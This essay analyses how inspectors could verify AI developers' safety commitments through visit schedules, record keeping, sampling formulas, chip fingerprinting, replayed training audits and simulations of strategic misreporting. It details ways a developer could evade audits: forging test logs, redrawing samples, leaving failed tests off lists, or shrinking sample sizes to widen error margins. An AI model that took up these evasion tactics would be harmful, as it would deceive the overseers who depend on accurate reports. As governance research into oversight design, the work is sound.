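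Known dates work better than random ones when they are close enough together. If the inspector comes every 60 days, a 60-day breach always includes a visit, and p is 0.8. The same number of visits at random times gives a p of only 0.51, because some visits bunch together and leave long gaps. But known dates lose this advantage as soon as the gap between visits is longer than the breach. A developer that expects a visit every 70 days can skip the whole test without risk, and even with visits every 60 days it can skip 50 days of the test.

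### Records in place of visits

If developers keep records for a year, an inspector can find evidence for 425 days instead of 60. Without records, the inspector would need about seven random visits a year to reach the same detection probability, costing $14 million instead of $2 million. Storing test logs for a year costs a developer very little by comparison, so requiring developers to keep records is probably the cheapest way to improve deterrence.

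Records are less useful if the developer alters them. Suppose altered logs reduce the chance that an inspector who arrives after the 60 days finds the breach from 80% to 40%. With one random visit a year and a year of records, p falls from 0.55 to 0.34 and the necessary penalty rises to $298 million. That is still not far from the result of four visits without records, at a quarter of the cost. Logs that a cloud company holds on the developer's behalf would be harder to alter.

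Developers may also keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) studied how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they warn that courts may order the disclosure of documents that a developer has shared with evaluators. The commitment should therefore specify which records to keep and for how long. Missing records should carry the same penalty as a missing test, so that a developer that skipped the test gains nothing by deleting the logs.

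Records deter breaches but do little to stop one that is under way. With one random visit a year and a year of records, the inspector catches 55% of breaches, but only 12% before the model's release. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls the longest acceptable delay before detection the "critical time". In the example, the critical time is 60 days if the aim is to keep an untested model off the market. Only more frequent visits or a permanent presence can improve the odds of detecting a breach in that time. If the aim is deterrence, a discovery ten months later deters almost as well as an early one, provided the developer can still pay the penalty.

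### Visits that deter and visits that inform

An inspector may want both to deter breaches and to learn how safe a developer is. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, show that the best inspection schedule is different for each aim. In their model, a firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. Quality rises or falls at random moments, and the firm's effort makes a rise more likely. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone, and the regulator commits to its inspection policy in advance.

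If the regulator cares only about the firm's effort, random visits at a constant rate are the cheapest policy. Known dates would encourage the firm to work hard just before a visit and relax just after it. If the regulator mainly wants information, reviews at regular intervals are better. Shortly after an inspection, the regulator still has a good idea of the firm's quality, so it would learn little from another visit. Its uncertainty grows with time, and regular intervals let it wait until there is enough to learn.

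When both aims matter, the best policy combines the two. After each inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" during which it isn't inspected. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool from which it picks at random.

The result depends on quality being persistent. A firm that neglects its work during the holiday is likely to have low quality afterwards, and a later visit will show it. This assumption fits commitments such as protecting an AI model's files from theft, because a security system neglected for two months will probably still have weaknesses in the third. It doesn't fit tests that can be skipped without leaving a trace, because a 60-day holiday would give the developer a safe period to skip them. The model also treats fines as unimportant compared with reputation, and Varas and colleagues expect that direct financial incentives would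 move the best policy toward fixed dates.

### How a breach changes the life of a project

Fixed dates can also be cheaper when a breach makes a project last longer. Suppose an investor pays a start-up until it achieves a breakthrough, and the next inspection will reveal any misuse of the money. An honest start-up may well finish before a distant inspection date, saving the investor the cost of inspecting it. A dishonest one makes no progress, so it will still be running on that date and will be inspected. The investor can therefore deter misuse cheaply by setting a distant date, since the inspection is mainly a threat to dishonest start-ups.

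When the aim is to prevent accidents, however, random inspections deter neglect better than scheduled ones. A developer that neglects safety may have an accident that ends the project before a distant scheduled inspection, so that inspection does little to deter it. A constant chance of being inspected the next day deters it more.

For example, suppose that without inspections, permanent cheating would be worth twice as much as honest work. If honest work ends the project twice as fast as cheating, random visits cost 50% more than equally effective visits on fixed dates. If cheating ends the project twice as fast, fixed dates cost 21% more than random visits. If cheating does not affect the project's length, the two schedules cost the same.

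Most safety commitments are meant to prevent accidents or theft, which favours random visits. But these comparisons assume that evidence of past cheating never disappears. An inspector who chooses the wrong schedule needs a few more visits if records are durable, but if they aren't, a known date can eliminate deterrence, as in the 60-day example. Random dates are also better if a developer can repair the damage just before a known visit.

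The inspector may also be able to choose what its monitoring detects. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, finds that the best monitoring then produces rare but informative signals at random times. To keep an employee working throughout, the employer should use signals that reveal bad news, and dismiss the employee as soon as one arrives. The employer must commit in advance to both the monitoring and the dismissal. A government that depends on a developer's products might find it hard to follow through on the dismissal.

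All these arguments for random visits work only if a rule binds the inspector. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that an inspector without such a rule does best with regular inspections, which it suspends while the inspected party admits to a problem. As in the inspection game, this inspector randomizes only when it is indifferent between visiting and not visiting, so it gains nothing from the randomness. Fixed dates also help in practice because outsiders notice when an inspector misses one.

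### Announcing where inspectors will look

An inspector can keep the dates of its inspections secret and still announce what it will examine or whom it will inspect. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) compares school exams with speed traps. If there are too few police to deter speeding on every road, they may do better to reveal where they are, so that drivers slow down at least on those roads. Similarly, Lazear recommends announcing the exact content of an exam to pupils who find learning difficult. If the content were secret, the reward for studying any one topic would be too small to persuade them to study it.

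Suppose the 60-day test has ten parts, and the developer saves $10 million for each part it skips. The inspector has time to check one part per release. If the developer skipped that part, the inspector has an 80% chance of detecting it and can impose a $50 million penalty.

| What the inspector announces | Expected penalty for skipping a listed part | Parts the developer completes |
|---|---|---|
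| Nothing, so any of the ten could come up | $4 million | 0 |
| The one part it will check | $40 million | 1 |
| A list of three, one of which it will check | $13 million | 3 |

The best policy here is to publish a short list and secretly choose which part of it to check. If the penalty for a missing part were above $125 million, it would be better to choose secretly from all ten parts, because even a one in ten chance of a check would make the developer complete them all. Lazear's case for announcements therefore holds only when there is too little monitoring, or penalties are too small, to deter every violation. Announcing the list is risky for AI safety because the greatest danger may be in the parts left off it.

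Police sometimes concentrate on an arbitrary group of people in the same way. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, give the example of 100 citizens, of whom 50 never commit crimes and 50 do so unless they are certain to be caught. Half of each group has brown eyes and half has blue eyes. Police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, all 50 potential criminals offend. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend.

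An AI inspector could use the same method when it is short of staff. Suppose there are 20 releases a year and the inspector can examine two. If it spreads its inspections over all 20, each release has a 10% chance of inspection. With a $500 million fine, the expected penalty is $40 million, so every developer skips its test. If the inspector instead draws eight releases by lottery, names them in advance and examines two of them, each of the eight has a 25% chance of inspection. That is just enough to deter a breach, so the developers test those eight models.

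Crackdowns are not always useful. Eeckhout and colleagues show that the best policy never needs more than two groups, and that the benefit of a crackdown depends on how the gains from crime vary among people. In the earlier case, where developers' gains were spread evenly between zero and $400 million, inspecting a tenth of releases deters a tenth of breaches however the inspector divides up the releases. In the current example, an inspector that can examine a quarter of all releases can deter everyone, so it has no reason to single out any group.

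Offenders must also be unable to move between groups. Eye colour is hard to change, but a developer can postpone a launch or split one release into two. The inspector should therefore hold the lottery after developers have registered their releases. Even then, the other 12 developers will know that nobody will check them. This may be tolerable for speeding but is much harder to defend for models that could cause a disaster.

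Announced crackdowns let an authority measure how well inspections deter violations. Eeckhout and colleagues used police records of 6.5 million cars in the Belgian province of East Flanders from 2000 to 2003 to compare speeding on roads with announced radar checks with speeding elsewhere. They estimated that the value of the lives saved by additional checks would be close to the cost of those checks. An AI inspector could make the same comparison between releases named in advance for inspection and other releases, though with 20 releases a year the estimate would be very rough.

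### When a developer can see the visits

Some breaches continue until an inspector finds them, and the developer gains more the longer they go undetected. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a model of this kind, which *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) calls the Avenhaus-Canty model. In the model, a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any breach, and one or more lighter visits during the year may find it sooner. The inspected party sees each visit and can wait until it is over before breaking the rules.

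Suppose a developer has promised to run a costly safeguard all year and saves $1.67 million for each day without it, the same daily gain as in the running example. A year-long breach earns $608 million, so if the only inspection is at year-end, the penalty must be at least $608 million. Adding a mid-year visit that never misses a breach limits any breach to six months and halves the minimum penalty to $304 million. If the visit has a 20% chance of missing the breach, the best date is earlier, around day 162, and the penalty must be at least $338 million.

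Keeping the mid-year check secret would improve on this. If the developer can't tell whether the check has taken place, it can't wait until afterwards to break the rules. The inspector's best plan is then to choose a random day in roughly the first 231 days of the year, with later days somewhat more likely. If the check never misses a violation, a penalty of $224 million is enough. A developer will always notice a visit to its offices, but Avenhaus and Krieger point out that remote surveillance can be unobservable. The developer would not notice an automatic check of logs held by a cloud company.

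Avenhaus uses the model to show how much the best inspection strategy depends on what the inspected party learns along the way. The result also depends on an agreement that fixes the number of visits in advance, so the inspector cannot save money by staying away, unlike in the ordinary inspection game. *Playing for time* (2005) analyses a sequential game of this type with false alarms and finds some equilibria in which the inspected party always complies and others in which it always breaks the rules.

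### Permanent inspectors

As visits become more frequent, the chance that one falls within a 60-day breach rises, reaching 100% when an inspector is always on site. In the running example, permanent inspection raises p to 0.8 and lowers the necessary penalty to $125 million, with or without records. A permanent inspector would probably also miss less because they would know the company well. At a detection rate of 0.95, the necessary penalty would be about $105 million.

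Permanent presence is expensive, however, and good records provide much of the same benefit. If a permanent team costs $5 million a year, the same money would pay for two and a half random visits.

| Policy, at $5 million a year | p without records | p with a year of records |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent team | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random visits | 0.27 | 0.76 |

The shortage of qualified people is another reason to prefer visits to permanent teams. If a visit takes three weeks, one team can either watch one developer all year or visit four developers about four times each. With a year of records to check, those visits would catch 79% of 60-day breaches at all four companies. For deterrence, permanent teams are therefore worth their cost mainly where records can't be kept or are easy to fake.

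Charnock and colleagues nevertheless recommend permanent teams, mostly for reasons other than deterrence. AI companies change their models, tools and internal monitoring so often that a single visit's findings soon go out of date. A resident team can investigate an incident immediately, check months later that a fix still works, and avoid setting up each visit from scratch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to giving outside reviewers ongoing access, and US nuclear regulators station inspectors at every power plant.

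They also explain why surprise visits, which do well in the formulas, are awkward at an AI company. The company may need time to vet the inspectors, find staff to supervise them and prepare secure laptops, and it might have to pause a large training run. Developers may not accept such visits voluntarily. Vetting a pool of inspectors in advance would remove some of these delays. A permanent team goes through the preparations once, and its inspectors can then look at anything within their remit without warning.

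The main drawbacks of permanent presence are the risk to company secrets, the staff it requires and the threat to inspectors' independence. Inspectors on site overhear conversations and see systems that have nothing to do with their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, separate work areas, checks on any material that leaves the building and a waiting period before an inspector may join a competitor. They argue that, with strict enough rules, inspectors could in some respects be a smaller risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

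Staffing is harder to solve, because evaluation groups would have to move people from pre-release model testing. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time, which is plausible but does not help in the first years.

Inspectors who share an office with a company's staff for years may also come to see things the company's way. The proposed remedy is for colleagues who work elsewhere to review the findings periodically. These reviewers can catch a lenient conclusion, but they are unlikely to notice a question that the resident inspector never asked. Rotating inspectors between companies would help with this, but would lose some of the local knowledge that makes a permanent team useful. The company's staff may also change their behaviour, for example by moving sensitive discussions to places inspectors cannot go.

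### Inspectors from a rival country

The most ambitious version of permanent presence would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls this "whole-lab inspection". The commentary argues that human inspectors could monitor an agreement to slow AI development now if both governments were willing to let them in. It is responding to sceptics who think the two countries cannot reach such an agreement until engineers have built monitoring technology that protects secrets and withstands government tampering.

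The inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Much of this information already exists, because companies save logs of their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could also question staff and use AI systems to search the records for possible violations.

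With this access, they could enforce detailed limits. To prevent AI systems from designing their successors without human control, inspectors would examine the jobs that use the most computing power and limit how long AI agents may work alone. They could also measure how much a model's abilities improve in the later stages of training and block its release if they improve too much. The two governments could use the time gained to develop better verification technology.

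Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about verifying rules on what data centres compute. Much of the disagreement is about how much a government would be willing to reveal, because an inspector who is allowed to read everything needs far less new technology.

An inspector with access to all of a company's code and messages could learn nearly everything at once, whereas theft takes time and usually yields only part of what the company knows. AI Frontiers is therefore too quick to conclude that legal access would change little. It argues that a determined state can steal trade secrets anyway, because employees change jobs and discuss discoveries on company messaging systems, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack networks. The safeguards that Charnock and colleagues propose would also be weaker here, because a waiting period before joining a competitor does little when the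 inspector already works for a rival government.

A country could also run a secret project outside the inspected companies. AI Frontiers argues that chip factories are few and hard to hide. Inspectors could compare manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, and also check satellite images and electricity consumption. This should expose a very large hidden project, but if a country has two million advanced chips and the count is accurate to within 5%, up to 100,000 could be missing without anyone noticing.

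If a country refuses access or later withdraws it, the proposal relies on deterrence. The other country could restrict exports, sabotage chip suppliers or launch cyberattacks on training runs. These measures are the penalty F in the deterrence condition, and F can be very large. But sabotaging shared suppliers would also hurt the country that did it and could start a wider conflict. A government might therefore hesitate to act on the threat, and a rival that expected this could refuse inspections at little risk.

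AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, which shows that rivals can accept inspectors at very sensitive sites. However, reading a laboratory's code reveals much more about how to build its next model than counting warheads reveals about how to build a warhead. The commentary does not estimate how many inspectors the scheme would need. Each would have to understand AI research well enough to recognise a forbidden experiment described as a permitted one.

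Inspectors from a rival state are unlikely to become too friendly with the company. They are more likely to exaggerate violations to slow the other side down, or to spy. A joint team could limit exaggeration if inspectors from both countries had to examine the same evidence and publish any disagreement. It would not prevent spying, because inspectors need to read the research to do their job.

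## Calculations and simulations: how much to sample

An inspector with access to a company still has to decide how much to check. A 60-day test can produce thousands of log entries, and a leading developer uses more than a million chips. The detection rate of 0.8 in the running example therefore depends on how many items the inspector examines and how many the developer has altered.

### The sampling rule

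Suppose an inspector checks each item with probability s, and k items are bad. One bad item escapes selection with probability 1 − s, and all of them escape with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of selecting at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the example of sampling 10% of the items in a collection (s = 0.10). The sample almost always includes at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only 10% of the time if there is just one. The size of the collection hardly matters. With ten bad items, the chance of including at least one is about 65%, whether the collection has 1,000 items or 10,000.

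Missing small breaches is tolerable if the developer gains little from them. Suppose the 60-day test leaves one record per day, and the developer forges a record for each day it skips. The inspector visits a quarter of releases, compares five of the 60 records with the raw logs, and recognises any forgery among those five. The developer gains $1.67 million for each day it skips.

| What the developer does | Chance that the five records reveal it | Gain | Penalty needed |
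|---|---|---|---|
| Skips 1 day | 8% | $1.7 million | $80 million |
| Skips 5 days | 36% | $8.3 million | $92 million |
| Skips 20 days | 88% | $33 million | $152 million |
| Skips all 60 days | 100% | $100 million | $400 million |
| Runs the full test but alters one result that would have blocked the release | 8% | $100 million | $4.8 billion |

A penalty that deters the developer from skipping the whole test also deters it from skipping a few days, but not from altering one decisive result. To have an 80% chance of finding that alteration, the inspector would have to check 48 of the 60 records. An inspector should therefore always examine the most important records, such as the final results, and sample only the rest.

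### Counting chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies the sampling rule to AI chips in order to catch a company or state that secretly trains a larger model than the rules allow. Software built into each chip would, at random moments, save a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips for tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer would then have to produce a training record that accounts for each fingerprint, so a single sampled chip from the forbidden run would be enough to expose it.

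The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

[log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(a × T × N)) × (1 − e^(−v × M)))] × M/T.

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, H is the size limit in computing operations, a is the number of operations a chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days, N is the number of chips the developer has, v is the number of fingerprints a chip saves per day, and M is the length of the monitoring period in days. The run needs H/(a × T) chips, and dividing that number by N gives the share of the developer's chips involved. The term with the exponential is the chance that an involved chip has saved a fingerprint.

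Shavit sets p at 0.9, v at 0.1 and M at 30. The formula then reduces to roughly

chips to inspect per year = 884 × (chips owned) / (chip-days the run needs).

Enforcing a limit of 10^25 operations on a developer with 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, would take about 771 inspections a year. Enforcing a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 would take only 60, because larger runs use more chips or last longer and so are easier to catch.

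A developer gains little by changing how many chips it uses and for how long. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each chip goes through more rounds of inspection, so the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time does not lower the chance. However, the calculation covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because fingerprints saved before a run reaches the limit do not prove a violation.

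Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor the whole world. With 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, enforcing a limit of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Two of these inputs are out of date. The first is the stock of chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that all AI chips sold by January 2026 had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If sales in 2026 kept to that rate, the world now has the equivalent of about 40 million H100s,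 compared with the 30 million that Shavit assumed. More powerful chips do not reduce the inspector's work, because a forbidden run then needs fewer of them.

The second is the size of training runs. In 2023, Shavit's table listed a run of 10^25 operations as a projection. By December 2025, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The largest run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

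The table applies Shavit's formula to these figures. The middle column assumes 2 million H100s, roughly what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 if, as Epoch AI estimates, it had 10–15% of the world's AI computing power.

| Size limit, in operations | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 2 million H100s | Inspections a year, 40 million H100s | Inspectors worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
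| 10^25 | 771 | 15,400 | 310,000 | 310 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 1,200 | 24,000 | 24 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 14 | 300 | 6,100 | 6 |

Enforcing a fixed limit takes more inspectors each year as the stock of chips grows, but monitoring only the largest runs takes fewer, because Epoch AI finds that these have grown about fivefold a year, faster than chip sales. Even an agency with 310 inspectors would be small, so staff numbers alone do not rule out the scheme.

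However, the size of a training run has become a weaker guide to danger. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, note that newer methods, such as having models reason at length before answering, have complicated the link between training compute and ability. The scheme also depends on chips that save fingerprints securely. Shavit said the design had unsolved problems and warned that many chips already sold lacked the security features it needs.

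### A draw that nobody controls

A developer that can influence the draw can keep its bad items out of the sample. Karamuk and colleagues designed a procedure called NoCherry to prevent this when the items must stay private, as with secret test questions:

1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of every item and sends the signed list to several independent servers.
2. Seconds later, a public network of computers publishes a random number that neither the developer nor the auditor could have predicted.
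3. That number determines which items the developer must reveal.
4. Anyone can compare the revealed items with the fingerprints. If the developer withholds a selected item, the auditor counts it as a failure.

The draw is fair if the network members who collude are too few to control the number and at least one of the required servers is honest. This is a working version of the publicly verifiable roulette wheel that von Stengel imagined, and it takes almost no computing time. Karamuk and colleagues fingerprinted 100,000 items on a laptop in a fifth of a second, not counting the time to read the files.

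The greater danger is that a developer draws the sample several times. It could register five versions of the same list and show the auditor only the one with the most favorable sample. With ten bad items among 1,000 and a 10% sample, this raises its chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. With one bad item, the chance of detection falls from one in ten to one in 100,000. To deter this, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain, or nearly $10 trillion in the running example, even if the developer also forfeited the gain when caught.

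To stop a developer from drawing repeatedly, each server accepts only one list under a given name, and the auditor checks what every server holds. The auditor must fix the name in advance, because a developer that could choose among several names or identities could still draw again.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Some commitments concern how a developer trains a model, such as which data it uses. Two research groups tested whether an auditor can check a training run by repeating small parts of it. In both designs, the developer saves the model's state at intervals and takes digital fingerprints of its records so that later changes can be detected. The auditor then picks stretches of the training run at random, repeats them from the saved states, and compares the results with the developer's records.

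Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, trained 2,700 small models, some honestly and some not. One method of cheating was to skip the last part of training and fill the gap with copies of earlier statistics. The auditor repeated ten randomly chosen segments of each run. If a tenth of the segments are fake, the auditor should miss all of them with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

| Share of the run that is fake | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed in the experiment |
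|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

To catch at least 95% of runs that are one-tenth fake, the auditor would need to check 29 segments, which take between one and four seconds to repeat for models of this size. An auditor who checked ten segments would find a single altered one only 1.5–12% of the time, and one might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

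Nguyen and colleagues also tried to spot fake runs from the statistics that trainers reported. No detector did much better than chance, because the cheaters had copied genuine numbers. An inspector that relies on a developer's own reports can be deceived in the same way.

The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the auditor trained a reference model for comparison. The spot-check took under 1.5 seconds. The models had at most 500,000 adjustable values, far fewer than any commercial chatbot, so these times are a poor guide to how long the procedure would take on a large system.

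In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) worked with much larger models, of up to 14 billion values. They studied fine-tuning, in which a customer pays an outside company to train an existing model further. Their calculation for a run of 200 steps, of which the auditor checks ten, shows how sample size affects the necessary penalty. They assume that the company, if caught, loses its gain and pays the penalty as well. The last column extends their result to an auditor that examines only a quarter of runs.

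| Altered steps | Chance of detection in an audit | Penalty divided by gain, every run audited | Penalty divided by gain, a quarter of runs audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 79 |
| 5 | 23% | 3.38 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 41% | 1.45 | 8.8 |

If a company stood to gain $100 million by altering one step, the penalty would have to exceed $1.9 billion to deter it, even if the auditor examined every run. If the company altered ten steps for the same gain, a penalty of more than $145 million would be enough.

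Xia and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could use warning signs to choose which steps to check. The auditor ranked steps by how unusual their reported results looked and spent about 80% of its checks on the top 15%. When the cheat was to quadruple the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, the top 15% contained 60% of the altered steps. The auditor needed 19 checks instead of 74 for a 90% chance of checking an altered step. When the cheat was to skip updates, the top 15% contained few altered steps or none, and the auditor needed 92 checks in two of three runs.

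In complete audits of a smaller model, targeting the checks cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two versions of the first cheat but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. These savings are optimistic because the researchers chose the number of checks knowing where the altered steps were. Targeted checks, like inspections prompted by tips about developers, still need to be combined with a minimum level of random checking to catch breaches that produce no signal.

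Repeating a step can take a long time, because the auditor may first have to repeat several earlier ones. In one test, training took 363 seconds and the audit took 145, even though the audit stopped at the first false record. Making training exactly reproducible for an auditor also slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13–50%. A developer would count that delay as part of the burden of inspection.

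### A developer that games its reports

Regulators often check a company's reports year after year, which gives it time to adapt. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a compliance score in each of 12 rounds. When the auditor checks a round, it learns the true score. It objects if the gap between the reported and true scores is larger than the margin of error,

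1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

where m is the reported score and n is the number of cases behind it. The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor catches the company, over 30 simulations. The company knows the dates of all audits, including the random ones.

| Company's behaviour | One audit | Audit every third round | Audits in four random rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exaggerates by 5 percentage points | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
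| Exaggerates by 5 points, but only in rounds without an audit | Never | Never | Never |
| Exaggerates by 5 points and bases the score on 100 cases instead of 1,000 | Never | Never | Never |

Random dates do not help in the second row because the company knows them. When the auditor kept the dates secret, it caught the company in every simulation, after an average of 1.3 rounds if the company always exaggerated and 2.1 rounds if the company tried to guess the dates. Auditing every round after a suspicious result did not help when the company knew the regular audit dates, because it was honest on those dates and never produced a suspicious result.

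The company in the third row escapes detection because a smaller sample widens the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 10, and more audits would not catch it. When every score had to rest on at least 500 cases, the first audit caught it, although this rule would also penalise an honest company with few cases to report. An AI developer's commitment to publish test results should therefore specify the number of test questions as well as the topic.

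The simulated companies follow fixed scripts and face no penalties, so the results cannot show how often real companies would behave this way. Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the exaggeration and the sample sizes to make these weaknesses visible.

### Cheaper inspections

Secure hardware could lower the inspection cost c by reducing the risk to secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system in which the developer loads an encrypted model into a sealed part of a computer and the auditor loads encrypted tests. Neither side can see the other's material. The hardware runs the tests and issues a signed result that identifies the exact model and tests. Users can later confirm that they are using the tested model, so they could detect whether a developer had tested one version and released another.

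The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the seal and $0.12 on a graphics chip. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51% and the full version 59%. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to about five times that of ordinary processing with suitable graphics chips. The developer and the auditor must both trust the hardware's manufacturer, and a flaw in the hardware could expose the developer's model or the auditor's tests.

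Automation could lower the other costs. O'Keefe and Frazier predict that AI systems will increasingly run safety tests, watch for incidents, write reports and deal with regulators. They suggest that some rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Regulators could also automate their own work and accept a properly installed compliance system as evidence that a developer follows the rules. An inspector would then have to check that system, since one fault in it could hide every breach.

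Some costs would remain. O'Keefe and Frazier note that AI agents cannot guard a building, replace tests that require human judgement or shorten a waiting period fixed by law. A promised 60-day test would still take 60 days, so automation would barely reduce the $100 million that a developer gains by skipping it.

When inspections are cheaper, the best policy is to inspect more often and set smaller penalties. In the earlier example, where the damage from wrongful penalties grew with the square of the penalty, the best penalty is proportional to √c and the best inspection probability is proportional to 1/√c, where c is the cost of an inspection.

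| Inspection cost c | Best penalty F | Best inspection probability q | Total cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $447 million | 0.30 | $1.2 million |
| $0.5 million | $224 million | 0.60 | $0.6 million |
| $0.2 million | $141 million | 0.94 | $0.4 million |

If an inspection costs less than about $0.18 million, the inspector should examine every release, and a penalty of $133 million is enough. That penalty could be enforced against more developers, because many that could not pay $447 million could pay $133 million. If large penalties did no damage, however, the largest possible penalty would be best at any inspection cost.

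For an inspector that no rule binds, cheaper inspections also lower the breach rate, as in the inspection game.

### Lists, draws and checks

The sampling formulas assume that the inspector has a full list of items. If a forbidden training run uses unlisted chips, no sample of the listed ones will reveal it. At full speed, 100,000 unlisted H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so most of the list would be easy to compile. However, the ownership data miss some chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, so an inspector would need the cloud companies' records as well as the developers'. Shavit's proposal would also have to exempt some chips at first, because inspectors cannot easily distinguish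 AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

Lists of documents have the same weakness. NoCherry can prove that an auditor saw a fair sample of the registered items, but not that the developer registered everything, so a developer that leaves its failed tests off the list will pass every time.

The formulas also assume that the developer cannot predict the draw. In SciCheck's design, the trainer may learn after each stage which segments from that stage the auditor has picked. Once all ten picks have come up, the trainer can safely fake the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the trainer cannot use past draws to predict later ones.

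Finally, the inspector has to recognise a bad item in the sample. If it does so with probability r, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − s × r)^k. With ten bad items and a 10% sample, lowering r from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance from 65% to 40%. A larger sample can make up for occasional oversights, but not for a kind of manipulation that the inspector never recognises. For example, ReplayAudit can confirm that a company trained a model on the data it recorded, but it doesn't test whether those data were harmful. An inspector can also verify all 60 daily records of a safety test and still not know whether the testers looked for the right dangers.

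## Experiments on audits and penalties

In the models, developers and inspectors carefully calculate what to do. Researchers have tested how people and organisations actually respond to audits and penalties, in laboratory games and in trials with villages, taxpayers, factories and other workplaces.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports on an inspection game that 196 people played at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. A computer then assigned half of them to be possible thieves and half to be inspectors for 30 rounds, and formed new anonymous groups of four in each round. The two possible thieves in each group could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to find out whether that person had stolen.

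A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection, never missed a theft when they inspected, and received 10 points if they found one. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 points in the other half. In equilibrium, people steal half of the time at either penalty, and the inspection rate falls from 5/6 to 5/25 when the penalty rises. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

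| | Equilibrium | Observed, penalty raised midway | Observed, penalty lowered midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, penalty of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, penalty of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The larger penalty reduced theft, although the theory predicts no reduction in equilibrium. Inspectors checked less often when the penalty was high, but the drop was far smaller than predicted. The average penalty for a theft therefore rose from about 3 points to about 9 in the group whose penalty went up midway.

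Participants didn't follow the deterrence condition closely either. In that group, a theft at the low penalty earned nearly 2 points on average after penalties, yet participants passed up about 40% of their chances to steal. At the high penalty, a theft lost nearly 4 points on average, but they still stole about 40% of the time. If developers behave like this, compliance will improve gradually as the expected penalty rises, and some breaches will continue even when the expected penalty is well above the gain.

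Rauhut and Junker used simulations to look for an explanation. Each simulated player estimated from experience how often the other side steals or inspects, then picked the more profitable option. Without errors, the players behaved on average as the equilibrium predicts. The simulations matched the real participants when a random element made up about half of each decision. Errors in estimating the odds were not enough on their own to produce this match. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter crime because people reason imperfectly, though they acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of randomness they chose. A dislike of stealing could also explain part of the pattern.

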